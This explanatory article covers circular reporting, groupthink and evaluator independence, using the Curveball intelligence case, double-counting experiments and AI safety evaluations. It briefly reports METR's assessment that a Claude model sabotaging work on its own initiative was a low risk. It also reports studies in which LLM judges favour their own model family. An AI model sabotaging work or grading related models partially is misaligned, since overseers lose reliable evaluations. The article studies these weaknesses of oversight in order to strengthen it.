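# Independent evaluation teams and circular reporting in organisations

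## What circular reporting, groupthink and evaluator independence mean

Organisations often ask a separate group, such as auditors, inspectors, safety testers or intelligence reviewers, to judge work before anyone relies on it. Their judgment is useful only if they could reach a different conclusion from the people who did the work. Evaluator independence refers to the arrangements that make this possible.

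In an invented example, a manager has to decide whether to put a home battery on sale. The engineering team reports that the battery does not overheat. The quality department goes through its checklist and reports the same, an outside consultant sends a third reassuring report, and the manager approves the sale. But the quality department took its temperature figures from the engineers, and the consultant worked from the quality department's file, so all three reports relied on a single test. In that test, the engineers ran twelve batteries for a week with temperature sensors on the outer casing, which would not detect a hot cell deep inside. This flaw made all three reports unreliable, even though nobody lied.

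### Circular reporting

Circular reporting, also called false confirmation, occurs when information from one source reaches a reader by several routes and the reader mistakes it for information from several independent sources. It happens in journalism and scholarship as well as in intelligence analysis, where the best-known example is the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

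*How false news can spread*, Tavlin's short educational film about journalism, describes the two basic forms of circular reporting. In the first, several publications carry the same initial item, and a later writer takes their agreement for verification. The battery manager made this mistake with the quality department and the consultant, who had both passed on the same result. In the second, one publication prints a claim, another reprints it, and the first then cites the second as its source. The battery engineers would create this kind of loop if they wrote in next year's safety file that an outside consultant had confirmed their result. Such a loop can deceive even the people who started it, because the claim comes back to them under someone else's name and often in different words.

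Tavlin discusses false information, but true information can circulate in the same way. The error is to count repetitions of one source as separate confirmations. If the engineers had put their sensors in the right place, the manager would have been right about the battery but still wrong to think that three parties had checked it. Someone may plant a story in several places on purpose, but careless attribution produces the same result.

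Two sources are independent on some point if an error in one would not by itself cause the same error in the other. Two witnesses who saw an accident separately are independent until they discuss it and agree on a story. Two thermometers that share a faulty power supply are not independent, and effectively count as one source.

To apply the test, a reader needs to know each report's provenance, meaning the record of where its evidence came from and who handled it. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a guide from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), uses "provenance" only for an item's origin or earliest known existence, and "chain of custody" for the dated list of people who held it afterwards. The guide also advises investigators to refer to the first copy they found online rather than the first copy that existed, since someone may have shared the item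 privately before it appeared in public. In practice, investigators can often trace provenance only to the earliest known copy and have to infer the true origin.

Circular reporting concerns evidence and is easily confused with a circular reporting line, which concerns management. A reporting line is the chain of managers who receive a team's findings and control its budget, staff and careers. It is circular when evaluators answer to the people they evaluate, as they would if the head of quality at the battery company worked for the head of engineering. Either problem can occur without the other. A quality department under the head of engineering might still gather its own evidence by buying batteries and opening them up. A consultant who answers only to the board might simply copy the engineers' figures.

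### Groupthink

Groupthink is the tendency of a cohesive group to seek agreement instead of testing its assumptions. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, developed the theory in the early 1970s, largely from American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. Members of a cohesive group may be capable and experienced, but they value their place in it and one another's good opinion, and each finds it easier to drop a doubt than to delay the group.

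Janis thought groupthink required more than cohesion. It becomes likely when a close group is also badly organised for argument: it hears little from outside, its leader states a preference early, it has no settled procedure for considering alternatives, and its members share a background and outlook. The risk rises further when the group is under pressure from an external threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, a recent failure that has shaken its confidence, or a choice in which every workable option seems morally compromised.

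Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Two involve an inflated view of the group, whose members wrongly believe it cannot fail and never question its morality. Two show a closed mind, as members explain warnings away together and stereotype opponents as weak, wicked or stupid. The other four keep the group uniform. Members censor their own doubts, take silence as consent and so believe that everyone agrees, and pressure anyone who objects. Some also appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the rest.

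Specialists who have examined good evidence separately will often agree, and they should, so agreement alone is not a symptom of groupthink. To tell groupthink from well-founded agreement, an outsider has to look at how the group came to agree: whether anyone proposed another explanation, whether the minutes record any doubts, and what happened to the people who raised them. Janis recommended giving members the job of objecting, and psychologists have since tested experimentally how well different kinds of dissent work.

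People can also share a mistaken assumption without any pressure to conform. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of the CIA's analysis directorate, describes this in his foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He recalls forecasts that had plausible premises, sound logic and almost unanimous support, but turned out badly wrong because one premise was false. Often that premise was an earlier conclusion that analysts had stopped questioning. Expertise did not prevent the error, and MacEachin adds that it could make it worse because of the confidence that comes with it. "Shared thinking" is therefore a better name for all these failures, and groupthink is the type that Janis explained.

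### Shared source, shared thinking, shared interest

An assessment can also fail because the evaluator and the people it evaluates benefit from the same finding. An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose from what the evaluation finds. Capture happens over months or years, as an evaluator comes to share the outlook or serve the interests of those it evaluates. A captured inspector may have no money at stake, so capture is partly a problem of shared thinking.

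The battery company could fix any one of these failures and still get the wrong answer. Suppose it removes the shared source by telling the quality department and the consultant to buy their own batteries and run their own tests. Everyone in the industry learned from the same handbook to put the sensors on the casing, so all three sets of data still contain the engineers' mistake.

Suppose instead that the company tries to reduce shared thinking by hiring a chemist and a former fire investigator, neither of whom would have trusted a temperature reading from the casing. If it then gives them the engineers' figures to review, they can object that the figures do not settle the question, but they cannot say how hot the cells became, because nobody measured it.

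Separate tests by people with different training would be a real improvement. But if they all lose a bonus when the battery misses the Christmas season, each has a reason to stop at the first good result or soften a bad one in the summary. Removing the bonus doesn't help with the other two problems. For example, a salaried inspector with no stake in the sale adds no information by copying out the engineers' table.

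These failures can also reinforce one another. A mindguard who keeps contrary measurements from the group leaves it with one source, and a team with a deadline tends to accept the convenient source as sufficient. Shared sources show up in footnotes and data files, and shared interests show up in contracts and organisation charts. Shared thinking is the hardest to document because people rarely write down assumptions that everyone in the group holds.

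### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be "independent" in at least six senses, and may be independent in some but not others. Readers therefore learn very little from the word unless they know from whom the evaluator is independent and in what sense.

| Part | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Did the evaluators gather their own data, or did the people under evaluation supply or select it? |
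| Method | Who chose the tests, the pass mark and the time available, and could the evaluators change them? |
| Career | Who hires, promotes and dismisses the evaluators, and do they hope to work for the evaluated team later? |
| Money | Who pays, can the payer cut the budget after a bad result, and do the evaluators hold shares or bonuses that depend on the answer? |
| Access | Which people, records and systems could the evaluators reach without asking those they evaluate? |
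| Publication | Who decides whether the findings go out, to whom, and what to take out of them first? |

The quality department had independent evidence because it bought its own batteries, but the handbook left it with little real independence of method. People usually use "conflict of interest" to refer to career and money. OHCHR recommends a similar check on any source of information, covering the groups a person belongs to, how they earn a living, who funds them, and whether they have ties to a party in the case.

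Access can conflict with the others, because an evaluator who works inside the organisation can usually see more but may need the host's goodwill to keep that access. Publication varies in degree. A finding may go only to the head of the evaluated team, or it may also reach the board, a regulator or the public. An evaluator may be sound in the other five respects and still change nothing if the only person who reads the report is the one with the most reason to shelve it.

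An evaluator could satisfy every row of the table and still lack competence, for example by not knowing where to put a sensor in a battery.

### The three lines model and internal audit

Large organisations already have a standard scheme, the three lines model, for separating those who do the work from those who check it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional association for internal auditors, introduced the model in 2020 as a revision of the older "three lines of defense". At the battery company, the engineers are in the first line, which makes the product and manages the risks that come with it. The quality department is in the second line, which oversees those risks by supplying expertise and by monitoring and challenging the first line. Internal audit is the third line and checks the other two. The governing body, usually a board, sits above all three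 lines and answers to shareholders or other stakeholders.

The lines describe roles, and the IIA does not require a department for each. One person may hold both first-line and second-line duties. All the lines operate at the same time rather than in sequence.

Internal audit is a function inside an organisation that checks its controls and reports to the board. It mainly provides assurance, which is independent confirmation that the organisation governs itself and manages its risks properly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

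In the model, several parts of independence are concrete duties of the board. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets the head of internal audit without management present. Auditors have a right to the people, resources and data their work requires. They must not give assurance on anything they run or recently ran, so a qualified outside party has to do it instead. Publication is the part of independence that the model does not cover. Internal auditors send their findings to management and the board, and a company can follow the model fully without making any findings public.

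The second line is less independent. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and in regulated finance the law sometimes requires this. The IIA holds that, even with such a reporting line, second-line roles "are never fully independent from management", because their advice forms part of management's decisions. IIA-Australia's *Factsheet CAE Roadblocks 2026* (2026) likewise places the first two lines inside the management structure and only the third outside it. Quality, risk and compliance teams are therefore always exposed to circular reporting lines.

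The IIA replaced its text on the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026 (*Statements of Position*, 2026). The new version addresses boards first and restates the need for safeguards when a chief audit executive takes on second-line work. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure remains.

The model protects less against circular reporting than against a circular reporting line. In *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter on coordination between the lines, the IIA argues that independence need not mean isolation, and cites its own standard that chief audit executives should consider relying on the work of other assurance providers. This saves effort, but it also means that a board could receive separate reports from management, the risk function and internal audit that all rest on the same engineering test.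 Reliance is harmless only if each report makes clear whose evidence it uses.

### What AI developers' safety evaluations test

At a company that develops advanced AI, an internal safety evaluation team or a third-party evaluator tests models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Gomez and colleagues give the usual grouping of catastrophic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and harmful action by a model operating autonomously. Evaluators measure what a model can do in these areas. They also test its safeguards, for instance whether it refuses dangerous requests and whether classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) still work when a determined user tries to get round them. The results affect whether the developer releases the model and under what protections. Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds,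 and a model that crosses one is subject to stronger restrictions on its use and tighter security. A developer can argue that a model below the threshold is safe because it is unable to do serious harm, but the argument for a model above it has to rest on the safeguards. If a model is wrongly judged unable to do serious harm, it can therefore be released with too little protection. The company that earns the revenue from a release also writes the framework and commissions many of the tests.

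## Tracing reports to their source and counting shared evidence once

To find out how much evidence lies behind several reports on the same question, a reader can list the claims, record where each one came from, diagram who relied on whom, merge the reports that share an origin, and then weigh what remains. Weighing comes last because people who start with it tend to count reports instead of separate origins.

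### The procedure

The reviewer begins by breaking each report into claims that could be true or false separately. In the home battery example, "the battery does not overheat" combines a claim about the casing, which the engineers measured, with one about the cells inside, which they did not. If the reviewer doesn't separate these claims, anything that confirms the casing temperature will seem to confirm the cell temperature too.

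For each claim, the reviewer then records who made the observation or measurement, when and how, who passed it on, what they changed, and any known doubts about the source. The reviewer should also look at the original item, because a summary can hide faults that are obvious in the original. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports of a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. All three came from one set of forged documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgery as soon as it examined copies, which had forged signatures, misspelled words and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday. The American embassy in Rome had received the documents in October 2002, but for months afterwards the CIA used the earlier reports to answer officials' questions.

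The reviewer next draws a diagram with an arrow from each report to whatever its author relied on. The battery consultant's arrow leads to the quality department, whose arrow leads to the engineers' test. An item with no outgoing arrow, such as a measurement or an eyewitness account, is an origin. If the arrows lead back to the starting report without reaching an origin, the reports in the loop contain no evidence. When authors do not say what they relied on, identical wording or a shared unusual mistake suggests copying. The reviewer can then draw a dotted arrow, do the later arithmetic with and without it, and give both results.

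Reports on the same claim that trace back to the same origin count as one piece of evidence. If someone along the chain adds their own measurement, it is a new origin and counts separately. If the quality department had opened one battery and measured the cells, its report would have contained one old piece of evidence and one new one. The same rule applies to objections, so three critics who repeat the same complaint count as one objection.

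### The arithmetic of repeated reports

To weigh a report, the reviewer needs its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. If a source would make the report in 80% of cases where the claim is true and in 20% of cases where it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by its likelihood ratio.

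Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which makes them 64 to 9, or about 88%. If all three reports repeat one source, only the first changes the odds, which become 4 to 9, or about 31%. Someone who has already reached 88% and then learns about the common source should divide the odds by 16 and return to 31%. A manager who acts on whatever is more likely than not would then reverse the decision.

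A repeated report can add some evidence if the person repeating it was more likely to pass on a true report than a false one. Suppose an editor checks stories and prints 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. The decision to print then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the original report left the odds that a story is true at 4 to 9, the editor's decision to print it raises them to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If the editor printed everything, the ratio would be 1 and the decision would add no evidence. A reviewer should therefore count a check as evidence only if someone can say what the check was.

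Judges can also overlap without copying one another, as when five specialists with the same training examine the same file separately. Let each judge's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of *n* judgments then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent judgments would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judgments:

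*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, since a hundred count as 1.66 and the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.2 count as 2.8, so it is usually better to look for judges whose errors are less correlated than to add more of the same kind.

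The correlation in the formula is between the judges' errors rather than their answers, which should correlate because good judges respond to the same facts. To estimate the correlation between errors, a reviewer needs past cases in which the right answer later became known. The formula also assumes that errors vary from case to case, so it does not cover a mistake that every judge makes in the same direction every time, such as putting the sensor on the casing. Averaging cannot remove such a mistake.

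The two calculations can be combined. If the judges' errors follow a normal distribution, and each judgment alone would multiply the odds by 4, five judgments correlated at 0.6 together multiply the odds by 4 to the power of 1.47, or about 7.7. A prior probability of 10% then rises to 46%. A reader who treated the five judgments as independent would multiply the odds by 1,024 and arrive at 99%.

### Curveball

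In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, the American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They were confident mainly because of a claim that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile factories, and almost all the evidence for that claim came from one man. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no such factories.

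The man, code-named "Curveball", was an Iraqi chemical engineer in the care of the German intelligence service. The Germans questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. The Germans passed the results to the human intelligence service of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent other agencies almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

The wording of the assessments became firmer. In December 2000 analysts wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq could produce agents in mobile units. At the time of the estimate, the agencies had three other human sources on the subject, each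 of whom had provided a single report. The estimate attributed its claims about mobile factories to multiple sources and did not mention how far it relied on one.

Merging the reports by origin would have reduced more than 100 of them to four sources. The DIA had declared one of the four a fabricator in May 2002, but it never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again in July. The other three were Curveball and two more sources, one of whom took back his story in 2003. Merging would have shown policymakers that the case depended on Curveball, whom the agencies had never questioned, though it would not have exposed him as a liar.

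Separating the claims would also have helped. CIA analysts believed that other evidence supported Curveball because imagery confirmed that buildings he described existed, and American contractors found that a factory built to his design would work. Neither finding showed that Iraq had built such a factory. Imagery of one site counted against him, because it showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

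The case also included circular confirmation. In May 2003 CIA analysts presented two captured trailers as probable mobile factories, a discovery that was supposed to confirm Curveball's account. But Curveball was himself a source for that discovery, because he looked at photographs of the trailers and picked out components like those he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

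Several people doubted Curveball well before the war. An American defence official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn a German representative told the head of a CIA operations division over lunch that Curveball might be inventing things, and warned that the German service would publicly deny this. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the Germans also refused to certify his information or give the CIA the original transcripts.

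These doubts did not reach the readers of the estimate, partly because the DIA sent Curveball's reports to many agencies while the CIA kept the messages about his behaviour to itself. No one accepted the job of vetting him either. The DIA's human intelligence service saw itself as a conduit and left the analysts to judge his credibility. They could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he said.

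The people with doubts about Curveball also did not know how much depended on him. The division head thought the lunch conversation was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. In December 2002 one of his subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball adequately and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst defended Curveball just as firmly. The official who called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, and wrote a summary that described Curveball as credible after "an exhaustive review". The summary mentioned only towards the end that the Germans might be lowering their opinion of him.

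The division head said that he then warned the CIA's deputy director in person and later raised the matter with Tenet by telephone, but both men told investigators that they remembered no such warning. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had told Powell of the doubts. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency soon withdrew all his reporting.

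A provenance record would therefore have had to let policymakers trace the estimate back to Curveball and see the doubts about him, and let the division head find the conclusions that relied on him. The agencies had no system for either. An official inquiry found that even after the DIA had begun attaching fabrication notices to the reports they concerned, nobody could look up which finished papers had used a given report.

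### Experiments on double counting

Nobody told the readers of the Iraq estimate how far it relied on one man, but in experiments many people double count even when they know that reports share a source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked students in Bonn to estimate an unknown number, such as the number of items in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. One group of 47 people saw all four estimates. Another group of 47 saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The researchers explained the arrangement, and participants had to answer test questions about it correctly before they could begin. Because the second group could see A's estimate, they could work out the other three from the averages, so both groups had the same information.

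In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, with an average of 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The average of those messages is 9.88, which is too high because A's estimate of 12 is part of all four. Enke and Zimmermann measured the mistake with a number χ, which is 0 for someone who corrects fully for the repetition and 1 for someone who simply averages the messages:

answer = correct average + ⅜χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

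In the round above, the median answer was 8 in the group that saw the separate estimates and 9.1 in the group that saw the averages. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann's appendix gives a median χ of 0.68 for people who saw the averages and 0.05 for the others. Most people corrected either almost fully or hardly at all. The mistake cost the group that saw the averages almost half of what people typically earned for accuracy.

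Tripling the rewards made people take longer but did not reduce the error. Experience may not reduce it either. In the round above, the true number was 10, so people who double counted came closer than people who reasoned correctly. In a separate market experiment, traders saw the true value and their profits and losses after every round, but still showed little sign of learning.

Other changes did reduce the error. It disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, but came back when the researchers added messages that repeated the same two estimates. These messages made the calculation no harder, so the main difficulty seems to be noticing the overlap. In another version, the researchers had 47 people work with both arrangements and told them to pay attention to which one applied. This reduced the average χ by about 0.25, roughly half its value in the original task. A hint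 to think carefully about what the intermediaries did had a similar effect.

Psychologists have tested whether people make the same mistake in everyday reading. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments with 240 people each. In the first, one group read four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting the opposite. A second group read the same five articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

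Citing four different experts raised readers' confidence by 15 points compared with the group given one article on each side. Citing one expert four times raised it by 13 points, which was not significantly different. Readers had noticed the repetition, since they could generally pick out the experts they had seen from a list. The second experiment used student essays about a Swedish tax, all built from the same six facts so that repetition could not add information. Confidence rose by 12 points with separate sources and 11 with a repeated one.

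In the third experiment, people had to identify the sources before giving their rating. They still did not significantly discount repetition, although a partial discount appeared when the researchers left out the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings. In the fourth, people first said which kind of agreement they would find more believable. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16% preferred a shared source. Even those who chose separate sources did not rate the two kinds of agreement significantly differently when they read the articles.

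In the fifth experiment, which was about a bear at a school, people did discount repetition. Separate witnesses added 23 points, while a single repeated witness added only 4. A witness either saw the bear or did not, but readers of an economic forecast might reasonably suppose that four journalists chose the same expert because she was the best, which would make their choice a weak check like the editor's. They might also suspect that four economists had used the same data. Later experiments by other psychologists support this second explanation, because people gave separate sources more weight when the researchers stressed that the sources were independent.

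There is another reason to be somewhat cautious about Yousif and colleagues' finding. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in a public register of repeated studies, lists one replication, by Boyce and colleagues in 2023, and records it as failed. The experiments in Bonn are firmer evidence because they had a correct answer and left no room for guessing why sources agreed.

Naming the source of each report in a footnote is unlikely to be enough. The experiments suggest that the writer of an assessment should merge reports from the same source before the reader sees them, so that a source with a hundred reports takes up one line. If the separate reports have to stay, the writer should state the overlap in the summary, next to the conclusion it weakens.

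### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

The same procedure applies to a document about AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. One section argued that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed that section in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion but finds that the section's evidence does not establish it. A reader who remembers only that METR agreed might think that both organisations found the same case convincing.

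Anthropic argues that the risk from automated research in any field is very low because the model cannot fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company, and automation would show up early in AI research. METR assessed this argument using evidence from several sources.

| Origin | Evidence | What rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own measurements | Estimates of how long a software task Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude models can complete | METR's agreement that the risk is very low, together with the public record |
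| Public record | Months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a risky field of science | The same |
| Anthropic's staff and answers | A survey of 16 employees, results of internal monitoring, examples of the model's mistakes, written replies to METR | Anthropic's conclusion; METR found the survey weak and the other material useful but insufficient |
| Anthropic's internal review | The company's own assessment of its report | None of the reasons METR gives for its conclusion |

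METR states this dependence openly. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic's case rested mainly on the survey because most of the company's tests of autonomous work were no longer hard enough for Opus 4.6. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

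Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It warned that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. It also pointed to the survey's wording, which referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

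The 16 answers may provide much less evidence than 16 independent answers would, because the employees work for the same company, read the same leading question and may have similar habits in using the model. Nobody has measured how strongly their errors correlate, but at a correlation of 0.3, the effective-number formula would count them as about three independent judges.

The internal review is a second reading of the company's evidence. It could have caught mistakes, but it is not another measurement of the model. METR identified the internal reviewers of a similar Anthropic report in 2025 as the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The risk report, the internal review and the survey count as one source because they all come from the company's staff.

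Neither Anthropic nor METR has measurements to support the second part of Anthropic's argument. METR thinks AI research would probably show signs of automation before other dangerous fields, but says Anthropic should argue this explicitly, ideally with evidence that compares the fields. METR did not investigate this in depth because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It recorded its own view as "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation is enough to call the risk low, partly because a model could greatly speed up AI research while people still chose the direction.

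METR's measurements and the public record are separate from Anthropic's survey, so METR's agreement has some independent weight. But the measurements cover only software tasks, and the public record depends on people noticing and reporting automation. The public record did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it could not have supported the decision to release it.

METR also relied on that record in an earlier review (METR, 2026), which examined a different risk, that Opus 4.6 might sabotage work on its own initiative. METR agreed that this risk was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. The May review also reuses material that Anthropic had supplied for the earlier one. A reader who treats the two reviews as separate reassurances about Opus 4.6 therefore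 counts the public record twice.

The version of a document also matters. METR reviewed Anthropic's report as it stood, and wrote a second review that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make in response to the first. METR counted the misreported survey answer as a significant problem in the original review, but in the updated one it had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends the original to readers. A corrected risk report and the updated review will agree on the points METR asked Anthropic to change, so that agreement should not be counted as new confirmation.

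Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it let METR say publicly that a review was under way. It used neither the veto nor its power to redact. Readers would still need to know about the veto to interpret a series of favourable reviews, because unfavourable ones might never have been published.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident in that rating, because the model had become too capable for the company's best task-based tests. As such tests stop being informative, more of the case depends on staff opinion, where shared assumptions are harder to detect.

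### AI models that grade related models

Shared assumptions can also come from the instruments. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that a language model often scores the answers in automated evaluations. Developers use models this way because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers.

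Suppose a developer uses its current model to write the questions for a safety test of its next model, and then to score the answers. Both models have learned from much of the same text and had similar training. If the current model does not recognise some kind of harm, it will probably leave that harm out of the questions and overlook it in the answers. The questions and the scores are therefore not independent safeguards, because both depend on what one model can recognise. If the developer then uses the scores to choose training examples, the gap can pass to the next model, which may later score the tests of its own successor.

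A simpler problem is that a judge may favour answers from its own family, meaning models from the same developer and series. This favouritism is hard to measure because the family's answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's scores with reference judgments of quality and counts only the excess as favouritism.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates favouritism from quality in another way. The researchers had each of four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers from all four, but no model judged its own answers. With 194 prompts, six pairings of families, both orders of presentation and four judges, this gave 9,312 judgments. The researchers then compared the support each family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other three. All four judges saw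 the same answers, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference.

All four judges favoured their own model family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points (6.7 on average). The more obvious method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This misleadingly made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. As a further check on quality, people compared some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. Accounting for their verdicts barely changed the estimated bias.

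Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this predictability, the measured effect fell by 61%, though they do not consider this proof of the cause.

Other studies found mixed results. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compared how different judges scored the same family's work. Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. Favouritism is therefore common but not universal, and its direction can change with the task.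 All these studies used ordinary writing and question-answering, mostly with models well behind those that developers now release, and none shows how large the effect is when a current model grades a related one for dangerous behaviour.

An evaluator who uses model judges can include them in the diagram like any other source, recording which model wrote the questions, which one scored the answers, and how each is related to the model under test. Using judges from several model families reduces the effect of any one family's preference. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the panel's make-up changed the result of 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a panel that represented all four families equally. Judges from different families can still make the same mistakes, so the evaluator also needs people to score a sample of answers without seeing the models' verdicts. The evaluator can then use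 those scores to estimate how correlated the judges' errors are and how many independent judges the panel is equivalent to.

Judges can be unreliable for reasons unrelated to family. When Awuni and colleagues showed the same two answers in the opposite order, the judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases.

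## Setting up a separate assessment cell and choosing whom it reports to

No office agreed to vet Curveball, and the people who doubted him did not know how much depended on him. An organisation can give such work to an assessment cell, a small unit whose only job is to judge plans, evidence or results that others produced. Some cells work as red teams, which attack a plan or conclusion to find its weaknesses. Others supply a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they disagree with it. Much of a cell's usefulness depends on decisions its founders make when they set it up.

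### The choices

A permanent cell remembers earlier mistakes and knows where to find the records. At the home battery company, it might recall that last year's model also passed a test with the sensors in the wrong place. It can also start work before anyone senior has noticed a problem. But its members are critics by profession, and colleagues may learn to discount them. A cell formed for a single question brings in people without that reputation, who return to their ordinary jobs afterwards. However, someone has to decide to form it, and that person is often the manager whose plan it would examine.

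A cell inside the unit it assesses hears about plans early and knows whom to ask, but its boss is responsible for the work it criticises. If the cell sits beside that unit, one superior manages both and can settle disputes between them, though that superior may already have accepted the unit's conclusion. A cell that reports directly to the board or minister can deliver bad news without going through anyone who would prefer to suppress it, but it is the last to hear what the engineers are worried about because they regard it as an inspectorate.

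Whoever can remove the head of the cell can influence its findings without giving an instruction. A fixed term reduces this influence, as does a duty to explain any removal to someone outside the chain of command. Control over the cell's funding gives similar influence. A project that pays for its own assessment tends to get one relevant to its needs, but it can also cut the budget after a bad result. Central funding prevents this, but then no project will defend the cell when the organisation looks for savings.

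The organisation must also decide what powers to give the cell. A cell that can start its own inquiries can examine subjects nobody has asked about, but it may spend months on one that no decision depends on. Access to raw evidence lets it find faults that a summary omits, but makes secrets harder to keep and takes up other people's time. If the cell can stop a decision, managers can't ignore it, but they may conceal problems from it, and once it has approved a project it has a reason to defend it later. A milder arrangement lets managers overrule the cell, but only after they have read its report and recorded their reasons.

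### Israel's Control Department

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. The following year Aman, the military intelligence directorate that produces Israel's main national assessments, set up a Control Department to contradict its own analysts. The department is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase that the magazine Al Majalla translates as "the opposite turned out to be true".

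The Control Department is permanent and sits beside Aman's Research Division, whose assessments it criticises. The heads of both answer to Aman's director, according to War on the Rocks. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes the department as well protected, with experienced officers whom the analysts respect. Its papers go straight to the director and all major decision-makers, and some warn of sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Kuperwasser had run the Research Division for five years, so his praise comes from the side that the department assesses. It is good evidence that analysts could accept the department, but weaker evidence that the department changed their minds.

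The commission of inquiry into the 1973 failure also proposed a more distant check, an intelligence adviser to the prime minister who would oversee all three agencies. According to Kuperwasser, the agencies made clear that they would paralyse and isolate anyone who took the job. Prime ministers did not want a go-between either, and the few attempts to create the post were short-lived. In *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, Roll finds that later reviews also led only to partial changes, because the institutions resisted and senior politicians lacked the resolve to overrule them.

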